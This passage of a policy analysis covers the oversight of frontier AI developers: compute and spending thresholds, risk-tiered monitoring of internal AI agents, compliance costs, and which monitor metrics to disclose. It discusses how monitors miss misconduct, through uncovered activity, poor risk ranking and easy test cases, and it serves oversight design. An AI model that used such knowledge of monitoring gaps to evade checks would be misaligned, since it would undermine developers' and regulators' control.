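Better training methods can let capable models fall below the thresholds. The same paper cites an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both thresholds.

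California lawmakers tried to address the falling cost of compute in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that an amendment would have limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. This would have protected smaller developers but also excluded dangerous models that were cheap to train.

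Training compute also doesn't measure the capability a model gains from running for longer. In AISI's tests, the best models could handle much longer cyber tasks with 50 million tokens than with fewer tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters, that many tokens take about 10¹⁹ operations, which is a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and none of them count as training. A developer that runs ten times as many agents has ten times as much activity to monitor, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

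Training compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before a model exists, whereas they may not discover its capabilities until months after training. A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But to do that, the Commission needs staff who notice such models and have enough evidence to act.

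### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a company's annual spending on AI R&D or compute as the main trigger. They expect this to cover the five to ten firms that develop frontier systems in the United States. They argue that many risks, such as careless handling of algorithmic secrets and sabotage by insiders, come from a company's activities rather than from the properties of a particular model.

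Monitoring of internal agents fits this argument well because the number of agents, the share that monitors cover and the number of people available to investigate all depend on the company. Two developers using identical models could therefore need very different amounts of oversight.

The next table applies three triggers to four invented companies. The spending limit of $1 billion is also invented.

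| Company | Over 10²⁵ training operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Over $1 billion in yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with many customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded research company with a 10²⁶-operation model and no revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company running huge numbers of agents on a smaller model | No | No | Yes |
| Small company with a cheap but dangerous model | No | No | No |

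A revenue test would not cover a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing. A spending test would cover that company and the one whose risks came mainly from inference. But none of the three tests would cover the small company. A large company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count affiliated companies together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models or particular uses but rely on them less. A combined system could apply company-wide duties to large developers and let regulators designate an unusually dangerous model from a small developer. This would cover the case in the last row of the table, but only if someone discovered the danger.

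### Risk tiers

Risk tiers save money by reserving costly checks for activities that could do the most harm. Bengio and colleagues want the heaviest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, and light rules for small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. OpenAI's August monitoring rules also used tiers, based on model capability.

The savings depend on how well workloads are ranked by risk. Suppose a developer has 1,000 workloads, of which ten involve serious misconduct. A detailed check costs $1,000 and catches 80% of bad workloads. A light check costs $20 and catches 10%. The developer gives detailed checks to the 100 workloads ranked riskiest and light checks to the other 900.

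| Approach | Cost | Bad workloads caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed checks on everything | $1 million | 8.0 |
| Tiers, with 9 bad workloads in the top tier | $118,000 | 7.3 |
| Tiers, with 5 in the top tier | $118,000 | 4.5 |
| Tiers, with 1 in the top tier | $118,000 | 1.7 |

A good ranking gives the developer most of the benefit for about an eighth of the cost, but if the ranking is no better than chance, the developer catches fewer than two of the ten. The cost is the same either way, so the developer can't tell from its accounts that a ranking is bad.

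OpenAI may have ranked its July cyber evaluation too low because it trusted the isolation. A developer could guard against this by ranking workloads by what would happen if one main safeguard failed. That would have ranked the evaluation higher, but it would also have ranked many harmless workloads higher and made the system more expensive.

Capability tests can't determine the ranking either, because they don't reliably rule out dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for large safety margins, which developers could reduce if tests improved. They also want requirements that tighten automatically when models reach specified capabilities and relax if progress slows.

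A developer that ranks its own systems saves money by ranking them too low. One remedy is to put a model in the higher tier until evidence supports moving it down, as OpenAI did with Astra when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Another is to check a random sample of the lower tier in detail. In the example with five bad workloads in each tier, checking 5% of the lower tier this way would add about $44,000 to the cost and find an average of one of that tier's bad workloads every five batches, which could reveal over time that the ranking was poor.

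### Public compute and redirected compute

Public compute could help evaluators do work they don't want to run on a developer's chips. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California. Evaluators with access to such a cluster could test models with downloadable weights, run their own monitors and analyse logs.

Outside researchers could not use public computing power to test a closed model unless the developer supplied the weights. Bengio and colleagues propose requiring frontier developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of development, including the ability to examine and fine-tune the model. Without such a rule, more public chips would do little to help outsiders evaluate unreleased models.

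A simpler rule would require developers to provide free inference to approved evaluators. Credits worth $10 million a year would equal less than 0.06% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its rate in the first half of 2026. But a developer could see what evaluators were testing and might adjust its models to the tests. This is the main reason to give evaluators some compute of their own, even if credits cost the public nothing.

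The Institute for Progress would redirect developers' resources from dangerous automated research to safer automation or wider use of existing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues hope that preparing for this now will prevent cruder responses later, such as broad bans on new data centres. They are unsure whether slowing research would do more good than harm.

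Developers would need little encouragement to redirect chips to wider use of existing AI, because it brings in revenue, as long as the chips could serve customers. But wider use also creates more activity to check. If monitoring customers' agents takes 20% as much compute as running them, about 17 of every 100 chips redirected to this use would have to run monitors. Safety research and defensive work, such as finding and repairing software flaws, may earn developers less and would need stronger incentives.

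OpenAI's restriction on Astra suggests that compute freed from a developer's riskiest research won't move to safety by default. A government could require developers to reserve a fraction of this freed compute for approved safety or defensive projects. This rule would have the same classification problem as a fixed share, but it would displace less ordinary work because it would apply only to compute the developer had already stopped using for its riskiest research.

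### Whether fixed costs favour large firms

eWeek argues that a 20% monitoring overhead will raise the barrier to entry for frontier developers. A percentage overhead does not by itself favour large companies, because a developer with a tenth of the inference pays a tenth as much. The disadvantage comes from costs that stay about the same at any size, such as building the monitoring system and writing safety procedures.

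Suppose these fixed costs come to $5 million a year. A developer with $10 million of monitored inference would pay $7 million in total, or 70% of its inference bill. One with $100 million would pay 25%, and one with $5 billion would pay 20.1%. The objection is therefore strong for small developers but weak for those spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the price. But a study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up, which could exceed the price of a small company's only product.

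The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost a business using such a system another €5,000–8,000 a year. At €50 an hour, this would pay for two or three hours a week. If the system made 1,000 decisions a week, the overseer would have less than 12 seconds for each. An estimate this low makes sense for occasional checks, but not for careful review of every output.

These estimates provide little information about frontier developers, because the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A rough calculation suggests these developers could afford audits. Ten auditors working for three months at $600,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million, or 0.3% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Illinois's annual audits may cost more if auditors have to repeat expensive tests.

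Thresholds protect most small companies from such costs, but a company with $499 million in revenue avoids duties that apply in full at $501 million. Lawmakers could phase the duties in, or base them on the amount of risky activity. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. A small developer of modest models would therefore need less evidence, while one with a dangerous model would still have to pay for adequate checks.

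### What developers could disclose

Disclosure rules let developers decide how much to spend on oversight, but they also let outsiders judge the result. Four measures would be especially useful to disclose, though each can mislead if a developer publishes it without the others.

| Measure | What it describes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of AI activity that monitors reach | The uncovered 1% may include the riskiest work |
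| Overhead | Compute used for monitoring | An inefficient monitor has a high overhead |
| Response time | How quickly the developer stops a problem | The clock may start only when someone gives an order |
| Detection rate | Share of known misconduct that monitors catch | The test cases may be easier than real ones |

Overhead is the least informative of the four because either waste or careful checking can raise it. Response time is more useful if it is measured from the start of the problem to the end of the model's activity. For OpenAI's September incident, that would be more than two and a half hours. The 35-second figure for Control Room covers only the last step.

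Coverage is best considered together with detection rate, because both determine how much misconduct a developer catches. If misconduct is equally common across all activity, a developer that monitors 98% of its activity and detects half of the misconduct there catches 49% overall, while one that monitors 60% and detects 90% catches 54%. Ranking developers by coverage alone would put the first ahead, even though it catches less.

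Measuring a monitor's detection rate need not cost much. A test with 100 planted cases, at $100 a run, costs $10,000 plus the staff time to design realistic cases. If the monitor catches 90 of them, its true detection rate on similar cases is probably between 83% and 94%. The developer should also publish the false-alarm rate, since a monitor could catch every case by flagging everything.

Developers have a better argument for keeping some details confidential, because a list of the misconduct that monitors miss would help attackers, and future models might learn from it during training. A regulator or an outside evaluator could examine the test cases while the developer published only the overall rates.

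Current proposals in the US Congress divide information in a similar way. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to publish how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model internally. Developers would also send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues support mandatory disclosure about risk management, but would let developers choose whether to publish information about the general science of AI.

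As Fist and colleagues describe them, those duties do not require a developer to measure its monitors' detection rate. This omission matters most for incident reports, because a developer with weak monitors will notice fewer incidents and so may report fewer than a competitor with better ones.
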